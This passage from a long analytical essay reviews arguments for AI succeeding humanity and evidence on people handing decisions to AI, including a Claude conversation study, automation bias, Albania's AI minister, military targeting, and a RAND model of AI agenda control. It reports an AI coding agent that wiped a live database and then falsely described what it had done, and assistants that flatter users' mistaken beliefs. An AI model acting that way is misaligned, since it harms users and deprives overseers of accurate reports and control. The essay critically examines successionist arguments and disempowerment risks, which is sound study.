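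Some people in the AI industry hold this view. Sigal Samuel's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) describes a symposium on the subject attended by staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. According to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier thinks that few people hold the view but that those who do are in influential positions.

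Giving up rule is a smaller step than dying out, and many people would accept only the first. Successionists also disagree about who the successors should be. Émile Torres, a critic of the whole movement, points out in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that many technologists reject replacement by machines but want humans to become something else, for instance by copying their minds into computers.

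### Moravec's descendants

Moravec combined the two ideas. He designed his pensions and built-in laws for people who stayed on Earth, but thought that from about 2100 the larger future would belong to what he called "Exes". These would be ex-humans, who had left Earth to become machines, and ex-companies, the space divisions of failed firms. They would redesign themselves and swap improvements until it was hard to tell which had begun as people and which as mining businesses.

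Moravec expects Exes to eat any neighbor that falls behind and use its matter, energy and useful thoughts for their own purposes. He thinks people who leave Earth late may usually meet the same fate, although a few might negotiate good terms beforehand. He still expects most Exes to behave decently. Each would keep a "constitution" of basic principles that it rarely changed, and honest Exes would find more partners because immortals with enormous memories would never forget a cheat.

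A good reputation helps those who have something to trade, so it would do little for a person on Earth who had nothing an Ex wanted. Moravec also concedes that even superintelligent planners could not predict the future well, so Darwinian selection would ultimately determine which principles survived.

Whether anyone human would survive in Moravec's future depends on his theory of identity. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he held that a person is a pattern in the head and body, and that "the rest is jelly". A machine that ran the same pattern would be the same person. The political scientist Charles Rubin objects in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003) that the machine would think much faster, never forget anything and want different things. Moravec himself expected our present memories and interests to end up, at best, in "a dusty archive". Rubin asks who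 the "we" that lives on would be. If his doubt is justified, people who become machines are being slowly replaced by them, and this needs the same justification as any other replacement by machines.

Robin Hanson's defense of replacement holds even if no humans survive. He argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that AIs are literally our descendants. In the general theory of selection, a descendant is anything that an earlier thing brought about and that shares its tendencies. Those tendencies can pass through DNA or through culture, which AIs absorb from us. Evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, even very different ones, while staying wary of rivals.

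That claim is about how creatures behave, and it doesn't establish what we owe to AIs. People also have human descendants. Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging include those who do least harm to the others, and a machine that priced someone's grandchildren out of their home would do badly by that standard.

### Sutton's next stage of the universe

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for succession to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. It has four steps:

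1. No government or organization represents humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They will go on to build minds more intelligent than ours.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI or technologically augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. He accepts that this could go well or badly, but encourages people to be proud of it. In his history of the universe, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. Plants and animals copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas the makers of designed minds would understand them and could change them on purpose.

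Today's AI does not fit this description well. Developers are in a position more like that of parents raising a child, whereas engineers decide how a bridge should behave before they build it. Developers have to run tests after training to find out a model's goals, and the tests can mislead them.

A later stage of the universe could be worse than an earlier one, so Sutton also needs an ethical argument. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton told a Toronto conference in 2023 that it was arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones and unethical to keep powerful AI systems as slaves. He would treat some of them as citizens, who could cooperate with people while pursuing different goals. He told Patel that people should not feel entitled to the future because they were here first, and that most of them already have little control over events. Extinction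 does not trouble him much if something carries on our understanding and consciousness. Garrison Lovely quotes him in the 2024 article *Can Humanity Survive AI* as saying that these "can go on without meat humans".

Patel agreed with all four steps but did not find them comforting. He said that calling the machines our offspring offers little reassurance, since the Nazis were human too. He also said that a Russian who was tired of the tsar still had reason to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks wanted. Patel wanted to give AI integrity, as parents try to do with their children, without dictating what it should achieve. Sutton doubted that everyone could agree on universal values, but said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed.

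That condition is hard to reconcile with his first step. If nobody can act for humanity, nobody can obtain its consent or hold the machines back until it consents.

### Dietrich's case for leaving the Earth to machines

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google executive who spoke with Sutton in Toronto, said history offers almost no examples of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), the philosopher Eric Dietrich starts from nearly the opposite claim, that humans are causing a mass extinction. He cites the biologist E. O. Wilson's estimate that half of all species would vanish within a century at the current rate of destruction.

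Dietrich traces some of the worst ways people treat one another, including rape and child abuse, to evolution, so he doubts that education can fix them. But he thinks art and science are worth preserving. He proposes that we build machines with our good qualities but not our bad ones, then go extinct and leave the planet to the machines and the other animals.

The biology only partly supports Dietrich's argument. Murder rates are many times higher in some countries than in others whose people are biologically much alike, so an evolved capacity for violence does not determine how much violence there will be. Even a good case for building the machines would not show that people should disappear. If the machines were as kind and capable as Dietrich supposes, they could help people do less damage, and forests could recover without human extinction. Engineers would also have to get the machines'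 character right before people disappeared, because nobody would be left to correct a mistake.

### Minds, species and favoritism

All these arguments rely on some version of three premises: minds matter whatever they are made of, machine minds could have better lives than ours, and people who insist on keeping control are merely favoring their own kind. In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for wanting to keep humans in charge.

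The first premise is hard to reject. If a machine can suffer, being made of silicon seems a poor reason to ignore its pain. Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, calls successionism false and dangerous in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), but he also thinks it is unsound to flatly deny that AI could matter morally.

The charge of favoritism does not follow from this. A family may refuse to give its house to a happier family without believing that the other family matters less. The second premise also does not show that replacement is acceptable, because adding good lives to the world is different from ending existing lives to make room for them. Someone who judges outcomes only by total well-being could deny this difference, but would then also have to allow a happier group of humans to replace the present population. Most people would object to that, and prejudice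 against machines could not be the reason.

### If nobody is home

The second premise also assumes that the machines are conscious. In Smithsonian magazine's *What Will Our Society Look Like When Artificial Intelligence Is Everywhere?*, the philosopher David Chalmers says that a world taken over by unconscious robots would be "about as disastrous and bleak a scenario as one could imagine". Bostrom has compared a world of technological marvels that nobody experiences to a Disneyland with no children. Such a world could have superb science and an enormous economy without anyone to benefit from them.

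Sutton's fourth step makes this a serious possibility, because power goes to whatever is best at getting things done, and a machine might be very good at that without feeling anything. In *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022), even a writer who welcomes AI successors thinks an unconscious AI could take control, a view the writer had only recently reached.

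Dietrich stipulates that his machines are conscious. He also expects them to find consciousness completely inexplicable, as he thinks we do, so their builders would have no obvious way to check whether they are conscious. The philosopher Susan Schneider has worked on a test in which researchers keep an AI off the internet, so that it can't learn how people talk about consciousness, and then look for signs of a sense of self. Current language models don't meet that condition because they learn from human writing, which includes discussions of consciousness.

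A successionist can reply that we have only outward signs of consciousness in other people too. But other people have brains like ours and share our evolutionary history, so their behavior is not our only evidence.

A successionist who was willing to gamble could favor replacing people without knowing whether the machines were conscious. Suppose a human future is worth 1, a future of conscious machines is worth 10, and a future of unconscious ones is worth nothing. If there is a 20% chance that the machines are conscious, replacing people now has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is more than the 1 from a human future. But if people can find out first, they can hand over only to conscious machines and otherwise carry on. That is worth (0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 1) = 2.8, minus whatever is lost through the delay. Hendrycks points out that this loss is small even on the successionists' own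 cosmic scale, at worst a few colonized galaxies for each year of waiting. The case for waiting depends on people being able to find out whether the machines are conscious, and to keep control while they look for the answer.

### What competition would choose

Conscious successors might still have bad lives, or care about nothing worth caring about. Competition favors whatever spreads, according to the selection argument. Duvenaud told Wiblin that, by default, the successors would be "locust-like beings" that want growth for its own sake. He saw a small chance that competition would instead produce marvelous beings with wonderful lives, and said he would find that "really cool" even if he had no part in it. But he would still consider that outcome close to doom if his family and most other people died.

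He said his estimate of the chance of doom would drop from 70–80% to only 5–10% if he thought that whatever flourished under competition was valuable. The remaining risk would come from a stable world power that prevented competition and got most of its values wrong. Someone who does think so could therefore accept nearly all of his predictions and still be fairly cheerful about the future.

### A chosen succession and an accidental one

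On the ethics, Duvenaud answers that people don't have to decide now which beings deserve the future. In his view, they should keep enough control to decide later, rather than let a competitive race determine the outcome. If people flourish for a long time and conclude that some other kind of being should inherit the universe, they can create it then. He thinks it would be very strange if the best possible world required everyone alive today to die first.

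Wiblin objected that some things might be valuable whether or not anyone believes they are. If so, machines might do great good after taking control, even if no human endorsed it, and satisfying the machines' own preferences might also be good. Duvenaud, who thinks that value depends on what is in our heads, called this "a really weird corner case". His better answer, which doesn't depend on his view of morality, is that if there are facts about what is valuable, people with time to investigate are more likely to act on them than competitors in a race that rewards growth.

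People deciding whether machines should replace them would be judges in their own case, and might never find a successor good enough. A commenter on *Alignment and Succession* argues that they can't avoid the question of what determines value by letting everyone pursue their own desires. In the commenter's view, that would lead to succession anyway, because researchers would get the powerful AI they want and the AI would then get the universe it wants. But if people do answer the question, the answer might favor replacing them. The commenter accepts that many versions of succession are obviously bad and that irreversible changes call for great care.

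Kulveit thinks successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then proceed as if they had shown that the one now under way is good. He wants humanity to become much wiser, individually and collectively, before it considers a handover. He also objects that most people want their children to inherit the future, so in practice succession would require force or trickery. He spends much of his essay arguing that the idea appeals to people who build AI because it lets them see themselves as heroes. That might be true, but people can believe something for flattering reasons and still be right, and readers complained that the same explanation could apply to people who warn of AI disaster.

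Moravec's scenario comes closest to a voluntary succession, because people who want to become machines leave and the others keep the Earth, though only for as long as its defenses hold. Other proposals would commit everyone. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo writes that the blogger Scott Alexander would let an AI arrange the world as it saw fit, once people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. She asks how anyone could be sure of that, and when most of humanity would get to consent. Amodei rejects government by AI for the same reason he rejects autocracy. Even if it worked better, he says, people should not trade away self-determination for efficiency or security (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Being Against Handoverism*).

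An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option for humanity. He expects a succession rather than choosing one. People can choose a succession only if they can still refuse it, and a society that had already let machines run its hospitals, farms and armies might have no practical way to refuse.

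## Are people handing over their decisions?

Successionists, skeptics and people who fear a handover all make claims about how much people already leave to machines. Researchers can test some of these claims by studying what people ask AI systems to decide, how carefully people check the answers, and who really decides when a ministry or an army adopts such a system. Researchers know much less about whether people could take back control of those decisions.

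### Private conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers wanted to measure what they call situational disempowerment, the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, press her to put jobs before wildlife when she cares more about wildlife, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

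She would still have her money and her vote, so her loss would be more personal than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. Sharma and colleagues think the two losses are connected. Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will compete with other people who use AI assistants. If the people with assistants win because they are faster, but pass on judgments they never really made, important work could drift away from human values even though a person still signs it.

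The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a user valued, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. Asking Claude "should I send this now?" counted as mild potential for distorted action, and leaving many decisions in different parts of life to Claude counted as severe. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. On a test set that people also rated, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of theirs. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "severe" and "moderate" as agreement.

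| What the model found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential for distorted value judgments, or for distorted actions | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had actually acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

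These shares are small, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential for distorted beliefs. The rate also depends on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

Users mostly asked for this kind of help. They wanted to know whether a partner was manipulative or what to write to him, and often seemed to send Claude's text word for word. Claude seldom invented facts, but it often agreed too readily with what users already believed, including that people were conspiring against them. Some users regretted the messages they had sent ("it wasn't me"). Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, presumably because they still held them. Others may have regretted a message but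 never told Claude, so the figures for actual distortion are probably too low.

Sharma and colleagues assessed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with at least a moderate potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it happened over months, and the researchers could not identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. The mix of ratings may also have changed. For example, if 5 ratings in 100 concern worrying conversations and 50 concern simple mistakes, and better models cut the mistakes to 20, the worrying share rises from 5% to about 7% even though nobody has become more dependent.

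Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with at least a moderate potential for distortion. Their ratings fell below average only where they had acted against their own values or judgment, often with regret. Companies use such approval to train models, so they could end up rewarding deference. To test this, the researchers used one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training. They ran it on 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so training of this kind would neither worsen the problem much nor correct it.

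The study leaves out much of the delegation that matters for machine rule. Its rating scheme treats help with technical tasks as harmless, and software development alone makes up about 40% of use. A programmer who lets Claude decide how a hospital's booking system ranks patients, and never reads the code, would probably get the lowest rating. The low figures are therefore reassuring about people's private lives, but they are little evidence of who makes the decisions at work.

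### How closely people check a machine's work

People often accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. In another experiment, students in a simulated emergency followed a robot away from the fire exits.

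Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton business school, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's judgment as one's own. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), they gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles over three experiments and secretly controlled whether an AI assistant's answers were right. In the first experiment, people with the assistant scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when its answers were right, and 15 points lower when they were wrong. The wrong answers therefore misled some people who would have solved the puzzles alone.

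Their deference may have been reasonable. On these figures, people do better with an assistant than without one if it is right more than 37.5% of the time. A good assistant is right far more often than that, so people who trust it will usually benefit, and will have less and less reason to check its answers.

People can also lose skills they stop practicing. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers, some before and some after the centers introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of the earlier patients and 22.4% of the later ones. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

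Not every lost skill matters. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. A hospital, however, still needs the doctors' skill to notice when the AI misses something.

AI agents make checking even harder because they take many steps on their own and ask for permission along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that reviews other people's studies, argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to judge each request as an expert would, remember what the agent has done so far, and foresee what could go wrong, while trying to do their own work. After enough requests, approval fatigue sets in and the user clicks without paying attention. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct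 because it passes its tests.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more a system can do, the less its operators practice and the less they know about what is happening, so they are least prepared in the rare emergency when they have to step in. A hospital director who spent one minute checking each of her four hundred budget lines would need almost seven hours. Nearly all of the lines would be in order, so she would find it hard to stay alert for an error.

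Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, tired users' clicks will train the next model to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. The high ratings in the Claude study suggest that this problem is realistic.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because tired people don't read them and they can be wrong. These are good replies, but much of the evidence behind them is early. For example, one brain-scan study found less connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, but that might only mean they had less to do.

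*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a theoretical paper by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), extends the worry from individuals to whole societies. In their model, good decisions need both general knowledge shared by a community and knowledge of the particular case. People add to the shared knowledge by making an effort to learn. An AI agent that answers each person's own question saves them that effort, so the shared knowledge shrinks. According to the Stone Center's summary, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off, and past a tipping point the loss can become self-reinforcing. The result depends on the assumption that AI doesn't add enough to shared knowledge to replace what people stop adding. Mathematical proofs produced with AI this year make that assumption look doubtful in some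 fields.

Experts on AI safety have already accepted that people can't approve everything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people can't approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends that people decide at set points, depending on the risk and on whether an action can be reversed, and that developers relax the requirements for agents that prove reliable. This is sensible, but the hospital board extends its system's powers in the same way, based on the system's record under supervision.

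### An AI minister, company sign-offs and military command

Albania has the best-known case of a machine in government. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and promised that public tenders, the competitions for government contracts, would become "100% incorruptible". But the decree that appointed the cabinet left Diella out. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, because the constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. DW found no evidence that Diella decided anything. On the government's website, Diella was still a chatbot that answered simple questions.

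A year later, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The head of the procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. In *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government announcement from the Media and Information Agency, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, also described AI in procurement as a future goal.

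Prosecutors accused senior officials at the agency that built and runs Diella, Albania's AI minister, of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella in the alleged scheme.

Officials therefore still decide Albania's tenders, although a machine has the title. This is the reverse of the arrangement that worries Kulveit and colleagues. If Diella does begin to score bids, the people who choose its data and criteria will be able to influence the results without signing anything. The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who would answer for Diella's decisions. Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement. According to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, he said that anyone with concerns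 would be able to check the process by hand.

A less well-known Albanian plan may matter more. The government intends to have 83 AI assistants for members of parliament working by the end of 2026, according to *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, a note by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. The assistants would record sessions, brief members on those they missed, and suggest what to say in debates. British members of parliament also appear to use AI to help write speeches, according to Sharma and colleagues. These systems only advise, since the members still vote, but a member who missed a debate would have only the assistant's account of it.

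Companies are delegating more work to AI while trying to keep the final say. Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to approve changes that junior and mid-level engineers make with AI, according to The Straits Times. The senior engineers have formal authority, but whether they really make the decisions depends on how many changes arrive each day, and AI greatly increases that number. An eight-month study of a US technology company found that AI raised productivity but also brought fatigue, burnout and weaker decisions. Agents can also act before anyone reviews them. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent wiped a live database and then gave a false account of what it had done.

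Armed forces keep the formal decision with a commander. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that defense contractors have built command software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes kill chains, the steps from finding a target to striking it. The US Defense Department's plan for linking its forces uses AI to sort incoming information and speed up commanders' decisions. The plan also covers nuclear command and communications, though this does not amount to letting AI launch a weapon.

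The commander's veto does little good without time to consider the strike. AI can shorten a kill chain from hours to minutes or even seconds, and can also find many more targets, according to the Straits Times column. A commander with ten seconds can refuse a strike but can't investigate it. Taking longer is dangerous when the enemy has equally fast systems. Public sources don't show how often commanders refuse, so outsiders can't tell how much commanders really decide.

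When something goes wrong in such a system, the person who approved the action may get the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Institutions therefore have a reason to keep requiring a human signature even after the signature has stopped affecting the decision.

### Public support for AI lawmakers

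Some voters would give AI more power than their governments have. For its 2021 *European Tech Insights* survey, the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about cutting the number of members of parliament and giving the seats to an AI with access to their data. Among European respondents, 51% were in favor, as were about 75% of Chinese respondents, while 60% of American respondents were opposed.

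The survey is old, and most respondents had probably never used a system like today's. The question also combined two proposals, and people who wanted fewer politicians may have cared little about who took the seats. The survey does show that many people don't find the idea absurd, but not that they would accept an AI's decision to raise their taxes or close their local hospital, or that they would give up the right to vote the AI out.

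### A committee with three AI members

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose a way to measure how far people have lost the power to decide. The report, published by the American research organization RAND, draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. It centers on decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a matter if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any one member left. In a nine-person committee that votes by majority, any five members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are 126 such coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones get, and how many of their members are human.

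They describe three ways AI can reduce human control. One is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions. If a hospital's budget committee shrinks from nine people to three because software does the preparation, two people can settle the budget, even though no machine has a vote.

In AI enfranchisement, AIs join the group that decides. Suppose three of the nine seats go to AIs that always vote together, while the six people vote independently and are equally likely to go either way. The AIs need two more votes for a majority. The six people can vote in 64 ways. The AIs lose in the one case where nobody sides with them and the six where only one person does, and they get their way in the other 57, or about 89%. In 15 of those 57 cases, four of the six people voted against them. Each person gets their way about 58% of the time, compared with 64% if all nine members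 were people voting independently. Only six of the 126 possible five-member majorities consist entirely of people.

The AIs have this advantage because they vote together, and three human allies would have it too. But people have to organize a faction and keep it together, whereas three copies of the same model may agree without arranging to. The six people could also organize, and any five of them could outvote the AIs.

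AI agenda control can leave every vote with people. The AI influences which options reach them, or in what form. Suppose nine people must spend a donation on a maternity ward, a scanner or an emergency room, and they vote on two options at a time. Their preferences are:

- Three people prefer the ward, then the scanner, then the emergency room.
- Three prefer the scanner, then the emergency room, then the ward.
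- Three prefer the emergency room, then the ward, then the scanner.

The ward beats the scanner by six votes to three, the scanner beats the emergency room by six to three, and the emergency room beats the ward by six to three. An AI that sets the order of the votes can therefore make any of the three options win. If the committee first chooses between the scanner and the emergency room, the scanner wins and then loses to the ward. If it starts with the ward and the scanner, the ward wins and then loses to the emergency room. Preferences don't often form a circle like this, but an AI that can leave options off the list can steer the result even when they don't.

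Benjamin Boudreaux considers agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms, because people wouldn't know about the options they never saw. In a RAND interview about the model, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he says people would no longer be in charge once AI had shaped all the options in front of them. That seems too strong. Civil servants shape most of the options that ministers see, and ministers still have some control as long as they can ask for different ones or consult someone else. The danger is greater if every adviser relies on the same AI.

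The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The coalition's members need not be machines, so a president whose obedient AI systems ran every ministry would also fit the definition. The model specifies what to count, but researchers would still have to count it in real parliaments, companies and armies.

### Persuading the people who decide

An AI could also leave people's options unchanged and persuade them to choose differently. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and professional canvassers, so it can be very good at this when it openly sets out to persuade. Hidden persuasion seems much less effective. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users'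 opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

This counts against the fear that a chatbot could quietly change a population's views through everyday use, although a one-point shift could decide a very close referendum. The result is less reassuring about officials. A minister who asks an AI for the best case for a policy is having something like the open conversation, perhaps several times a day. Velez and colleagues also tested a chatbot that disagreed with its users. In the Claude conversations, the AI most often distorted users' beliefs by agreeing with them, and a minister may be slower to notice when an adviser does that.

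### Delegation and the power to take it back

People do delegate decisions to machines, often willingly, and they check the work less as the machines improve. None of the cases above shows an institution trying and failing to take its decisions back. Claude's users could stop using it, and Albania's government could retire Diella now without disrupting any tenders. But few institutions have had reason to try, so the absence of failures is weak evidence that they could succeed.

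Boudreaux shares the worry that a loss of control could become permanent if machines are unwilling to give control back or people lose the skills to take over. He adds that the cost of removing AI from many institutions at once could have the same effect. He suggests tracking three warning signs: how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to measure such things when companies release new models.

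The override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If a hospital director rejected 5% of her system's proposals last year and rejects 1% this year, the system may have improved, or she may have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the proposals to see whether the reviewer catches them. If she still catches nearly all of them, the low rate suggests that the system has improved.

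That test would show whether she can judge the system's work, but not whether the hospital could manage without it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations separately assess whether they could restore human decisions if they had to. The Polish centers come closest to having done this, because their doctors went back to working without AI for some examinations. They managed it at once, but found precancerous growths in about a fifth fewer patients than before.

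## Would ownership and the state protect people who are no longer needed?

Humanity might be able to live like a retired surgeon, who has no say in how her old hospital treats its patients but can live well on her pension and shares. Machines would do the work and make the decisions, and people would live on what they owned and what the state paid them. The surgeon's savings are safe because courts would punish anyone who stole them, and because judges and police officers expect to retire one day too. If machines did the judging and policing, humanity would need some other reason to expect its income to continue.

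### When people could no longer live on wages

People need such protection only if they can't earn a living. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as machines approach the ability to do everything people do. It divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to perform them. In the model, people can do every task, while machines can do only those below a limit that rises as computing power grows. The economy needs all the tasks, so doing more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another.

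Automation has two opposite effects on wages. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the work that still needs people. It also concentrates the same number of workers in fewer tasks, which makes their work less scarce. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there are ten units of capital (machines and other equipment) for each unit of labor. Wages rise to almost seven times their original level by the time machines can do a little over 80% of tasks. They then fall, and are back where they started when machines can do 91% of tasks, even though output has grown elevenfold. Only people can do the other 9%, but there are now enough people for those tasks that human work is no scarcer than machine work.

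This example holds the amount of capital fixed. In a growing economy owners save and build more machines, which makes workers scarce again, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of the race:

| How machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| The share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1% a year and never reaches zero | They keep rising, roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
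| Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of harder tasks remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In Korinek and Suh's model, with the numbers they chose, wages can rise forever if the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by less than about 18% a year and never reaches zero. If machines become able to do every task, wages then collapse, however much people save.

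The model can't predict whether or when this will happen. The limits of 5 and 20 years come from a guess that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. Wages don't fall to zero in the model because it treats people and machines as equally good at any task both can do. If real machines were far better, wages might be too low to live on. Korinek and Suh find that a society could keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. But if something like minerals were in fixed supply, wages would fall even in the slowest scenario, after peaking at about ten years. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) concludes from the differences among these scenarios that governments should be ready to adapt.

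The model's most important assumption for the retirement of humanity is that one typical household supplies all the labor and owns all the capital. When machines can do everything, that household grows much richer despite the fall in its wages, because the economy it owns expands by 18% a year. A real family with no savings would be ruined, because its wages would fall and it would own no capital to make up for the loss.

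### Living on property

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued for ownership in a January 2025 comment on Kulveit and colleagues' summary of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He pointed out that retirees live comfortably on savings, investments and welfare. He argued that under the rule of law, people could likewise own land, businesses and shares, and trade them with AIs for whatever they needed.

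Ian Turner, another commenter, asked how the law could bind beings so much stronger than people. Barnett replied that the rest of society is already much stronger than any one person. It could easily kill her and take her property, but she doesn't live in fear of this because society as a whole upholds laws that protect her. He thought similar laws could protect people from the combined power of AIs.

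Turner was not persuaded, and asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system to keep people out of their habitats. His comparison exposes a weakness in Barnett's. Most people support laws against theft partly because they might be the next victim, but machines might never need protection from people. However, the law also protects infants, who cannot defend themselves, because adults care about them. A law could protect people from far stronger machines only if those machines cared about people or relied on the same law themselves.

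Barnett has proposed a way to create that second kind of machine. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) suggests giving AIs legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive us. An AI with savings would have some interest in courts that protect savings, but its share of the world's wealth could also grow at people's expense. Barnett can accept that. In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he objected that the word "disempowerment" doesn't distinguish a world in which people receive less than 1% of all income but live very well from worse ones.

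Even 1% could be plenty. Paying $50,000 a year to each of the world's eight billion people would cost $400 trillion, more than three times what the world now produces. In an economy a thousand times as large, which Duvenaud considers possible, it would take less than 0.4% of output. This holds only if land and energy don't become much more expensive, and someone would still have to be willing to pay. Rich countries could already end extreme poverty abroad for a small share of their income, but they have not done so.

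Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups might use AI to seize power, puts less weight on the law and more on who receives the income. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that once wages disappear, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are people and could use AI advisers to invest it. Even if AIs earned wages, companies could quickly build more chips and run more AIs, and competition would push wages down to the cost of the computing they ran on, leaving the AIs nothing to save.

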